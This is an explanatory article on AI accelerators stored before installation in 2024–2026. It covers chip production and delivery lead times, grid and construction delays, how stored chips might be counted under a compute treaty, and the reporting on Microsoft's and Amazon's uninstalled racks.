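# AI chips stored uninstalled while data centers wait for power, 2024–2026

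## How an AI chip gets from the factory to a working data center

In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of AI chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because of a lack of powered buildings (quoted at length in Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*). An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia sells the most, under the name GPU, while Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. Between 2024 and 2026, some buyers received chips before they had the electricity or buildings to run them, and stored the chips in warehouses. The questions here are how many AI chips are normally in storage, how much that number varies, and what a treaty limit on stored chips would have to allow for. Companies rarely disclose how many they have stored,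 so any answer rests on indirect figures, and interpreting those requires some knowledge of what happens to a chip before it is used.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a good example. It is a liquid-cooled rack, a cabinet of servers delivered as one unit, and Nvidia lists its contents as 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. In July 2025 CoreWeave, a GPU cloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), became the first AI cloud company to start one up. Dell built and delivered the rack, which stands in a data center owned by another firm, Switch. Data Center Frontier's *AI at Scale* names Moonvalley, a video-generation start-up, among CoreWeave's customers. A census would list this rack under CoreWeave if it counted by owner, under Switch if it counted by location, and under whichever customer was renting it at the time if it counted by user.

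### From wafer to finished rack

The GPU begins on a silicon wafer, usually at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. After the wafer is tested and cut, TSMC mounts the logic dies (the parts that calculate) next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base, a process called packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, assumes that the wafer is complete about ten weeks (range eight to fourteen) before the finished accelerator ships or sells, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. Nvidia carries the unfinished chips on its books once it receives the dies. Memory and packaging capacity were both scarce in 2025, and a shortage of either can leave finished dies waiting.

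The next step is server assembly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest GB300 AI Servers Will Start Shipping In H2* lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec as contract manufacturers of the GB300 servers. Most buyers do not seem to get complete servers from Nvidia. Epoch AI cites one estimate that Nvidia's own packaged servers made up only a fifth of its data center revenue in the previous chip generation, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. Ownership at this stage therefore depends on the contract. It also means that Nvidia can record a sale before the GPU goes into a server, so its sales figures run somewhat ahead of the delivery of working racks.

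How long assembly takes depends on how new the design is. In March 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025) expected the GB300 chip to enter production by May and full racks to ship in growing numbers from the third quarter, at least two months later. It also warned that assemblers would need extra time for testing and customer validation. Later racks presumably take less time. Faults can also cause long delays. The GB300's predecessor, the GB200, had technical problems at the end of 2024 that disrupted production and delayed shipments, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* reports that these included overheating, leaking coolant, software bugs and bad connections between chips. GPUs held up by such faults are finished and sold but have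 not yet reached a data center operator.

The assembler tests the rack before shipping it. Dell's GB300 racks arrive assembled and tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. This shortens the work at the data center. A rack weighs well over a tonne, and transporting it should take days, or a few weeks by sea. Customs or a missing export license can delay it for much longer. The purchase contract determines whether the seller or the buyer owns the rack in transit.

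### From the warehouse to the first customer

Many racks go straight to a data center. Others wait in a warehouse until their destination can take them, so the wait has no usual length. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon used to take ownership of a rack only once it was finished and delivered to a data center, but now takes ownership earlier and keeps racks in intermediate warehouses until the site is ready. Under the old terms, a rack in the same warehouse would have counted as a supplier's stock. A change in when ownership transfers can therefore raise the number of chips a buyer has in storage even if no chips move.

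Installation means rolling the cabinet into place and connecting it to power, the network and a cooling loop. The building has to be ready for this, and few ordinary server halls are. RDP's *GB300 NVL72 anatomy of a 120 kW rack scale AI factory*, a vendor's guide, puts the rack's sustained draw at about 120 kilowatts. Security On Screen's *How Vertiv and CoreWeave are orchestrating AI innovation* describes CoreWeave's installation as built for about 140 kilowatts. A finished building that has power and cooling and needs only the servers is called a warm shell, which Nadella said he was short of. By this stage the buyer normally owns or leases the rack but may not control the building.

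RDP says a deployment typically takes about 16 weeks, which covers power, cooling, integration and software. Some of that work can happen before the rack arrives, so a rack at a well-run site probably waits less than 16 weeks. CoreWeave, at the quick end, says in a later company post, *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*, that it brought up its GB300 systems "in a matter of weeks".

Energization, when a site or hall receives the electricity it needs to run its equipment, can happen before or after the racks are installed. It takes little time, but a late grid connection or transformer can delay it for months. If the building is leased, the owner of the chips may be able to do little to shorten the delay.

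The rack's owner or operator then runs acceptance tests, which are trial jobs that check whether the machines work together under load. CoreWeave argues that working power and cooling are no longer enough to show that a system is ready, because real workloads need computing, networking, storage and scheduling to work together for two weeks straight. Such a test adds weeks to the schedule, and if it fails, technicians have to go back to the cabling. Customers then start using the chips, but the owner stays the same. Most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

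A chip's waiting time is the interval from its delivery to its first powered use. Microsoft tracks something close to this, which it calls dock-to-live time. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported cutting dock-to-live time by nearly 50% over the fiscal year for new GPUs in its largest regions. It did not give the time in days or say which dock it measures from. If it measures from the dock at the data center, weeks in an outside warehouse would not count. Microsoft has a financial reason to shorten the wait. It told investors that opening its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin six weeks early that spring allowed it to recognize revenue sooner.

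### Four conditions that look alike in the news

*Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) uses "idle" for racks that have not yet been installed, and TechSpot calls them "dark GPUs". Both labels could also describe chips in quite different situations, and the differences matter for any count.

Some chips are still with the supplier. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of work in process and $3.8 billion of raw materials, according to Epoch AI. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an older model, in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once exports were approved. Those chips were finished, but they still needed a license and a buyer, so more power for data centers would not have moved them out of storage.

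A stored chip has reached its buyer but has not yet been installed in a powered data center. The GB300 racks Amazon is keeping in warehouses are the clearest example.

Chips can also be installed before a data center has power, for example when the racks are bolted down and plumbed in but the substation outside is unfinished. Strictly, these are stored chips too, because the building has no power. But an inspector would find them in a data center instead of a warehouse, and they could start running soon after the building gets power because they are already installed.

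An idle chip is installed and powered but has little or no work. CoreWeave describes a small-scale case, in which a stalled job ties up GPUs that keep costing money but produce nothing. A whole cluster can also go idle if its owner lacks customers, and more electricity would not help in either case.

### Why a treaty would separate stored from installed chips

A negotiator trying to limit a rival's AI capacity has to consider both what the rival can compute now and what it could add before anyone had time to respond. Installed chips provide the current capacity. Stored chips are a reserve that the owner can bring into use as fast as it can find data center space with power, without waiting for a factory. A single limit on all chips would count stored and working chips the same way, while a limit on installed chips alone would let each side build an unlimited reserve. Stored chips are also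 harder to verify, because a warehouse full of racks looks much like any other warehouse, whereas outsiders can try to measure the power a large data center draws and the heat it gives off. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, made a similar distinction between deployed and non-deployed launchers.

### Chips, H100-equivalents, dollars and gigawatts

Public figures on AI hardware come in four units. Here is one GB300 rack in each of them.

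| Unit | One GB300 rack | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 GPUs | Differences in speed between models |
| H100-equivalents | About 180 | Memory, networking and real-world performance |
| Dollars | Roughly $3 million to $4 million | Discounts, and the cost of the building |
| Power | 0.1 megawatts for the GPUs alone, about 0.2 with everything around them | How hard the chips are actually working |

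Even chip counts, which seem the safest measure, can be ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell GPU contains two, so the company had shipped three million packaged chips. Treaty drafters would have to specify whether they meant dies or packaged chips.

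An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert other chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, a GPU in a GB300 rack equals about 2.5, which gives the 180 in the table. These ratios compare specified peak speeds, not measured performance, and Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

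The dollar figures rest on a few price reports. Epoch AI cites an HSBC estimate of $3 million per GB300 rack and a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million. At those prices, $1 billion buys 250 to 333 racks, or 18,000 to 24,000 GPUs, including the networking and other parts inside the racks. Nvidia's inventory can't be meaningfully added to Amazon's purchases in dollars, because accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so $1 billion of it represents far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in the older GB200 rack, costs about $6,400 to produce, so $1 billion of finished B200s would be about 156,000 GPUs.

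Power figures can be misread in a similar way, because press reports often omit whether a gigawatt means the power delivered to racks or the supply to the entire site. Each GPU in the rack can draw up to 1,400 watts, or about 100 kilowatts for all 72, and the complete rack needs 120 to 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, including servers, cooling and other overheads, or about 200 kilowatts per rack. A gigawatt therefore supports around 600,000 of these GPUs if it means power delivered to racks at the low figure of 120 kilowatts, and around 360,000 if it means the supply to the entire site.

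The power needed per H100-equivalent also falls as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 8, 2026, put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with the chips alone able to draw over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 550 for the GPUs in a GB300 rack. The total has wide error margins and covers chips ready for installation whether or not they are online, so it already includes an unknown number of stored chips.

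## Why chips arrive before the power and buildings

Buyers of AI chips can usually get the chips sooner than the electricity to run them. Racks take months to make, buildings take one to two years, and large grid connections commonly take three years or more. A careful buyer therefore commits to the grid connection and building first and orders the chips last, so that everything is ready at the same time. If the building or grid connection is delayed after chip production has started, the chips are ready before the site is.

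### How long each step takes

Chip delivery dates are set in private contracts, so the lead time has to be estimated from the production steps. Processing the wafer takes some months, and packaging, rack assembly and testing add roughly three to four more. A reasonable guess is six to twelve months from order to delivered rack for a customer with an allocation, meaning an agreed share of the supplier's output. Amazon's managers have said the company typically buys servers "a few months" before a data center enters service, according to Bryant's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026).

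Construction is slower than chip delivery. Construction alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. The whole process, from buying land to handing over a finished data center, can exceed four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers.

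The building also needs transformers, which bring the grid's voltage down to a usable level, and switchgear, which protects and isolates circuits. Before 2020, delivery of a high-power transformer in the United States took 24 to 30 months. It can now take as long as five years, according to Sightline figures in Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* (2026). Five years looks like the high end. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, gives 128 to 144 weeks (about two and a half years) for transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. One small part can delay a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted lead times of three to five years for the bushings of a component called a tap changer.

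The grid connection is often the longest wait. A spokesman for Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centers, said in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) that a three-year wait was "generally consistent" with most of the United States. Waits are longer in crowded areas. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, said it expected connection times to grow by one to three years, with some customers waiting as long as seven. Waits do not seem to have improved much since then. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues put them at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

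A developer can avoid the grid by generating power on site, usually from gas. But a gas plant needs permits, a pipeline and turbines, which have a queue that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe only as "multiple years". Their example is Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico. Its turbine plan listed two possible models, "depending on availability for purchase". Oracle switched the plan from turbines to fuel cells in April 2026, but the fuel cells need the same pipeline, which has not been built. Federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would get the site in the first half of 2027.

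### How an order placed on schedule arrives early

With the lead times above, suppose a developer plans to open a site in January 2026 that will draw 100 megawatts in total. It would hold about 500 GB300 racks, or 36,000 GPUs, costing $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The example also assumes that the chips take nine months to arrive and that the site opens six months late.

| Date | Power and building | Chips |
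|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Developer requests a grid connection, with a three-year wait | |
| June 2023 | Developer orders the main transformer, with a 30-month wait | |
| September 2024 | Construction starts, with 16 months to go | |
| April 2025 | | Buyer orders 500 racks for delivery in nine months |
| Late August 2025 | | Chipmaker finishes the wafers |
| September 2025 | Utility moves the connection from January to July 2026 | |
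| January 2026 | Builder finishes the hall, which has no power | Racks arrive |
| July 2026 | Energization | Racks run for the first time |

In this example, the wafers were already finished when the utility changed the date it would supply power, and the buyer would have needed the supplier's consent to delay or redirect the remaining work. The racks therefore wait six months in a warehouse or the unpowered hall, even though nobody ordered too early.

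The utility's estimate was off by six months, a modest error for a three-year infrastructure project but two-thirds of the chip order's lead time. Small percentage errors in power and construction schedules therefore leave chips waiting a long time. A shorter chip lead time would help, since the buyer could order after learning about more of the delays. If this buyer had ordered in October 2025, the racks would have arrived on time, in July 2026.

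Sometimes the chips delay the building. Core Scientific, a developer building in Texas for CoreWeave, cited redesign work related to changes to Nvidia's GB200 as one reason it was running late, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

### Evidence that power is late

The best-known empty buildings are two data centers in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Gittelsohn and Ma reported in November 2025 that both buildings stood vacant because the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, could not yet supply them fully. In 2019, Digital Realty applied to build one, and in 2021, Stack Infrastructure sought planning approval for the other. Each is meant to hold 48 megawatts of computing equipment. The utility is spending $450 million on an upgrade it expects to finish in 2028.

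The sites had some power. Stack advertised 12 megawatts for immediate lease in its brochure, and Digital Realty hoped to secure the rest of its 48 megawatts by the end of 2025. No one reported chips in storage for either building. Both developers cater to local cloud customers who want short transmission delays, and neither would discuss its leasing.

The case does explain why developers will risk finishing a building early. Digital Realty spends 20% to 25% of the final construction cost on the shell, and its fully equipped US centers average $13.3 million per megawatt. At those rates, a 48-megawatt shell costs roughly $130 million to $160 million, and somewhat more at Silicon Valley prices. Filling it would take 340 to 400 GB300 racks, costing $1 billion to $1.6 billion. A large landlord can tolerate the expense of an empty shell, but a full set of racks with no power costs about ten times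 as much.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, tracks requests to connect from "large loads", which include factories and bitcoin mines as well as data centers. These requests rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 they had reached about 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, ERCOT's chief executive told the state senate (Vegas, 2026, in *ERCOT Update*). The grid's record demand is 91 gigawatts.

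Very little of that queue is close to needing chips. In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) split a total of 445.8 gigawatts by stage:

- 321 gigawatts had no studies submitted.
- 93.7 gigawatts were under review.
- 22 gigawatts had met the planning requirements.
- 9.1 gigawatts had approval to energize.

By July the approved amount was 9,456 megawatts, 2% of what applicants had requested in June. ERCOT (2026) added up each site's highest consumption and found that 4,370 of those megawatts were in use that month.

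The gap of about 5 gigawatts is power that sites have approval to draw but are not drawing, perhaps because the building is unfinished, the owner is filling it in phases, or the equipment has not arrived. Using each site's all-time peak instead, ERCOT counted 5.9 gigawatts as energized in April and only 3.2 gigawatts as approved but not operating. Any chips held up by the Texas grid would belong to projects without approval, most likely among the 22 gigawatts that had passed their studies. ERCOT does not publish how many of those projects have a finished building.

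Approval dates can also move suddenly. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections to the ERCOT grid during an audit of the queue. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to file the audit results on December 10, Utility Dive reported. It also postponed the first of its new joint connection studies (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That study allocates capacity for 2028 to 2032, so most of its projects should have no chips on order yet. But a buyer who had ordered racks in the spring for a Texas hall expecting approval in the autumn would have had no warning of the pause.

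### Is half of the 2026 capacity late?

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the US data centers planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from Sightline's data, and SemiAnalysis said the claim was wrong.

Sightline tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches Powerstack newsletter* (2026). About 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. About 5 gigawatts of that was under construction, and the other 11 had only been announced. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. In the United States, Sightline counted about 12 gigawatts due that year, with roughly a third of it under construction.

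The forecast of delays also rests on the previous year's record. TMIA, which reposted Sightline's outlook, reasons that 30% to 50% slippage in 2026 would be unsurprising because 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and another 10% of projects changed their dates without much notice. Semafor gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity, and the two shares could differ quite a bit. Later accounts embellished the forecast by changing "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". Axios reported that Sightline had nine cancellations in its database.

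Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say they check permits, utility filings and satellite images for each site, and move projects without financing or equipment orders to 2028 or later in their forecast. They say two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use, which would make Sightline's figure far too low. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for buildings that hyperscalers construct themselves and by less than 5% for leased ones.

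That stability is limited evidence of accuracy, because a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong. Outsiders also cannot check the model, which SemiAnalysis sells. The article lists as a success a prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026. That prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, and the article came out in June, six months before the date it was meant to predict.

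The article's detailed cases, which include real delays, are more convincing. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised Nebius, a GPU cloud, 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of the year. A satellite image from mid-December showed workers still installing the cooling for the second half of the first 50-megawatt building. SemiAnalysis concluded that about 25 megawatts was running. If Nebius had bought chips for the original schedule, about three-quarters of them would have had to wait.

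Later evidence fits both Sightline's and SemiAnalysis's accounts of the announced projects. In October 2026 Bryant cited the market intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large projects announced for the year had not broken ground. Those projects take a year or more to build, so they will miss 2026, and Sightline was right to distrust their dates. SemiAnalysis had never counted on most such projects. The capacity that actually opened in 2026 can't be fully counted until the year ends, but early in the year a Sightline analyst told Axios that it was on track to beat the 2025 record of nearly 6 gigawatts worldwide.

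ERCOT's data allow a partial check and show surprisingly little growth. In October 2025, ERCOT (2025) observed 4,126 megawatts of approved large load in use. The figure was 3,883 megawatts in March 2026, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), and 4,370 in July. Use therefore rose by a net 244 megawatts in nine months, while approvals grew by nearly 2,000. Bitcoin mine closures could be masking some new AI load, and a site with its own gas plant may draw little from the grid. Even so, the Texas data show no sign of a rush of new grid-powered data centers in the first half of 2026.

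SemiAnalysis's approach is more useful for estimating how many chips are in storage. A speculative campus with no financing has no racks on order, so no chips go into storage if it never opens. The estimate depends on delays at real sites late in construction, which a national year-end forecast can miss. If a site's opening slips from March to September, the December total does not change, but its racks may spend six months in storage.

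### Why buyers take delivery anyway

A buyer whose building is late could ask the supplier to hold the chips, but several pressures work against this. Because the contracts are private, it is hard to judge how much each pressure matters.

The first reason is scarcity. When chips are in short supply, a buyer who turns down a delivery can expect the supplier to offer it to someone else. The electrical equipment market, where terms are better known, works this way. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now routinely prepay 10% to 15% to hold a place, and that manufacturers give the slot to the next customer when an order falls through. A chip buyer who expects similar treatment has reason to accept racks early, because refusing them over a three-month delay at the data center could mean a much longer wait for replacements.

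The buyer may also have no right to refuse delivery. Chipmakers and server assemblers commit to buying wafers, memory and other parts months ahead, so they have a strong incentive to write firm delivery dates into large orders. A buyer who postpones after production has started may owe a penalty or have to pay on the original schedule while the supplier holds the goods.

Commitments to customers give companies another reason to get chips early. Nscale, a London GPU cloud, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply computing to Anthropic. Its stock market filing describes "only limited relief in the event of supply-chain delays", and Anthropic may be able to leave without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates, Bryant reports. Such a company already risks a late building. Holding the chips early removes the risk that they will be late too, and lets the company start installing them at once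 if a hall opens ahead of schedule.

Memory is a large part of the cost of an AI server, and its price rose sharply from late 2025. A buyer who expects further increases may prefer to take racks at the agreed price and pay to store them. Amazon's move to take ownership of racks earlier shows that even a very large buyer will sometimes accept hardware before a site is ready.

### Reasons to wait

Storage space is cheap compared with the hardware, so most of the cost of waiting is the money tied up in it. In the example above, a six-month delay on $1.5 billion to $2 billion of racks costs $45 million to $60 million in interest at an assumed 6% a year, and the racks earn nothing in the meantime.

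Aging probably costs more. A stored chip does not wear out, but newer models make it less competitive just as quickly as if it were running. If the owner expects five useful years from the racks, six months in storage uses up a tenth of their value, or $150 million to $200 million. Bryant thinks hyperscalers probably do not want to warehouse chips that might become outdated before they can be powered up. BloombergNEF has suggested removing older chips from working data centers and giving their power to the newest ones. That would shorten the wait for new chips, but the old ones might end up in the same warehouses.

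Warranties are a smaller consideration. If a three-year warranty runs from shipment, six months in a warehouse uses up a sixth of it. A buyer who leaves racks in their crates also finds faults later, and by then the supplier may have shipped many more racks with the same defect. This matters most for a new design, as the GB200 was in 2024.

These costs give buyers good reason to keep waits to months rather than years, and large companies have more ways to do so. A hyperscaler with dozens of sites can often send racks to another hall that has liquid cooling and spare power. A GPU cloud with a single new building has nowhere else to put them, so the same delay is likely to leave a much larger share of its chips in storage.

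## What Microsoft and Amazon have disclosed about stored chips

Microsoft and Amazon both appear to have had chips in storage, even though they have many sites to choose from. Neither has said how many chips it stored. The public evidence is mostly Nadella's podcast remark and some internal documents that journalists obtained.

### Nadella's remark

Nadella was speaking on the BG2 podcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two to three years. According to a partial transcript by Tom's Hardware, Nadella replied that nobody can really predict cycles of supply and demand. He said the biggest issue was power, or the ability to finish buildings fast enough close to power. A company that can't do this "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting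 in inventory", he said, adding, "In fact, that is my problem today." He said he lacked warm shells to plug the chips into, not a supply of chips.

The sentence about inventory is conditional. The next one describes Microsoft's situation at the time, but "that" could mean either the unplugged chips or the slow construction. The natural reading is that Microsoft had at least some chips waiting, since he was explaining why a shortage of chips was not his problem. He gave no number, chip model or length of wait. Any company that receives racks every day has some that are not yet installed, so his words are consistent with a few thousand GPUs or several hundred thousand.

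Some press coverage made the claim more firmly than Nadella did. TechRadar's headline, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, keeps his conditional wording, but the article opens by reporting that he said Microsoft has chips in inventory. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, uses Nadella's words to express his own belief that most of the GPUs in the AI buildout are in storage. Nadella did not say that most GPUs were in storage, at Microsoft or anywhere else.

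He also had a reason to blame a lack of buildings. He had been asked about a glut, and it is much less embarrassing for a company that sells computing to be short of power than short of customers. Later evidence supports him, though, because it shows that Microsoft was short of working chips and so had every reason to install the stored ones. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and its other cloud services rose 43% in the quarter to June 2026, and that demand still exceeded capacity. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, ahead of Azure customers.

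### Why Microsoft ran short of buildings

Microsoft contributed to its own shortage by pausing some data center projects in early 2025, because its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, was worried about building too much. Bloomberg reported this in September 2026. A Chinese summary by 李, *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, adds that many executives later regretted the decision and see it as an important cause of the current bottleneck. Microsoft has since had to restrict new cloud subscriptions in some important American and European regions, and has lost some business to competitors.

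The pause can explain only some of the stored chips. Most halls that Microsoft might have started in early 2025 would have opened in 2026, after Nadella's remark. Microsoft also knew about the pause before it had to order chips for those halls, so it had time to order fewer. It could still have ended up storing chips if it ordered for the demand it saw and hoped to find space later.

Hood described progress in a memo to staff after the July 2026 results. IT之家's *微软CFO艾米·胡德：我们大力投资AI，现在已经看到回头钱了* (2026) reproduces the memo in Chinese. She put the quarter's capital spending at more than $41 billion, and thanked the infrastructure team for bringing new capacity into use and the engineers for getting more business out of each new gigawatt. Microsoft opened 31 data centers and added a gigawatt of capacity that quarter, eWeek reports, and said customers quickly took up the new Azure capacity.

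The cut in dock-to-live time that Microsoft reported in July is the best sign that its stock of stored chips may have shrunk since Nadella spoke, but it isn't proof, because the number of chips waiting also depends on how many arrive. If the wait halved while deliveries to Microsoft doubled, it would have as many chips in storage as before.

### The 2.2 million chips and the 2 gigawatts

On August 17, 2026, the Guardian published an investigation, which Zitron worked on, into how many AI chips Microsoft has. Internal documents showed about 2.2 million accelerators installed by mid-2026, not counting chips in storage.

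The investigation found far fewer chips than Microsoft's data centers seemed to need, which might suggest that the missing ones are in warehouses. The Russian trade site ServerNews explains the reasoning in *Баланс не сходится* (2026). Microsoft had 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024, according to an internal presentation, and has reported adding 5 gigawatts since. If all 10 gigawatts served AI, they would need about 6.4 million accelerators. A more cautious estimate, based on 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024 plus the same 5 gigawatts, was about 4 million.

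Those estimates exceed the 2.2 million chips in the documents by 1.8 million to 4.2 million. Storage can't plausibly account for the larger gap. At $3 million to $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, 4.2 million GPUs would cost $175 billion to $233 billion. Microsoft has spent about $280 billion since 2022 on land, buildings and AI computing equipment, including the installed chips.

Bloomberg's September report suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the Guardian's expected totals were too high because they treated most or all of Microsoft's capacity as AI capacity. The report put Microsoft's total capacity at about 12 gigawatts, of which only about 2 were centered on AI chips. The rest runs ordinary cloud computing, and Microsoft is still adding capacity for it. A site near Atlanta, due to add about 300 megawatts in 2026 and eventually more than a gigawatt, is mainly for general-purpose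 processors, according to 李.

The Guardian's conversion works out at about 1,560 watts of data center capacity per accelerator. At that rate, Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts would run 1.3 million chips, well below the 2.2 million in the documents. The two reports probably measure power at different points. Zitron used the exact mix of models in the documents, mostly H100s and H200s, to calculate that Microsoft's installed GPUs represented 1.993 gigawatts. That is about 900 watts each, not much more than the 700 watts an H100 draws by itself, so it can't include all the cooling and other equipment on a site. If Bloomberg's figure also covers only computing equipment, the two reports agree closely.

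Bloomberg's figure measures Microsoft's owned and leased data center capacity, so it does not count stored chips either. It also excludes capacity that Microsoft rents from GPU clouds such as CoreWeave.

Public statements by Nvidia implied that Microsoft should have had about a million Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, but the documents showed fewer than half that number installed, ServerNews reports. Blackwell racks need new liquid-cooled halls, so a shortage of buildings would affect them first. If all the missing GPUs were in storage, Microsoft would have more than half a million uninstalled.

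There are at least three other places those GPUs could be, or could seem to be:

- Data centers that Microsoft runs for OpenAI may not appear in the documents. Zitron was unable to verify whether OpenAI had a separate allocation.
- GPU clouds may have installed some of the chips that Nvidia's statements associate with Microsoft.
- The expected million may be a count of dies, as Huang's six million Blackwells were. If so, the real expectation was about 500,000 GPUs, and little or nothing is missing.

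Timing could also explain some of the difference. In April Microsoft said its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was coming online, but satellite images showed only part of it running. In May the company acknowledged that it had not yet launched the site. The site became fully operational in June. Counts taken a few weeks before and after a site of that size opens could differ considerably.

Company sources also told the Guardian that Microsoft's total number of AI chips had hardly changed in a year. This is equally consistent with new chips piling up in storage and with Microsoft removing old chips as it installed new ones. In the second case, its computing power could still have grown considerably, since a GB300 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s.

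Microsoft said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and rested on incorrect assumptions. A representative pointed out that the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own and those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, but did not say which assumption was wrong. Bloomberg's figure suggests that the objection was fair for the expected totals, which depended on assumptions about capacity. The objection is weaker for the 2.2 million figure, which came from Microsoft's own documents.

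### Amazon's Early Rack Receipt

In October 2026, Business Insider reported more specific information about Amazon, drawn from internal emails from August and a recording of a September staff meeting. In the emails, Amazon's new practice of taking ownership of racks earlier is called Early Rack Receipt, and Amazon also pays for the racks earlier. According to a German summary, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), Amazon did this because the hardware was scarce and the supplier might otherwise allocate it to another customer.

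The Chinese-language article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (龙) reports that Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it in a data center, which left suppliers to finance racks in transit. TechSpot reports that Amazon paid slightly earlier, on delivery.

Amazon would receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that for the foreseeable future, according to a forecast in one email. Some racks would have to wait, according to the emails, because certain sites had floor space for them but too little power to turn them on. This differs somewhat from Nadella's problem, which was a lack of finished buildings. Amazon could presumably have put some of the racks in the unpowered space, but a warehouse may suit it better because an uninstalled rack can go to whichever site gets power first.

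In the emails, at least one supply chain team complained that it had no clear forecast for getting the racks into data centers. An Amazon spokesperson responded that the company regularly stages finished hardware near its sites, called this "best business practice", and denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing the racks.

Both accounts could be true. One team may lack a schedule that another team has, and large companies do stage equipment near building sites so that installers don't have to wait for it. If a rack normally spent a week or two in the warehouse, that would be routine staging, but several months would mean a backlog caused by late sites. Neither the leaked emails nor the reply, as the press has reported them, includes the normal storage time.

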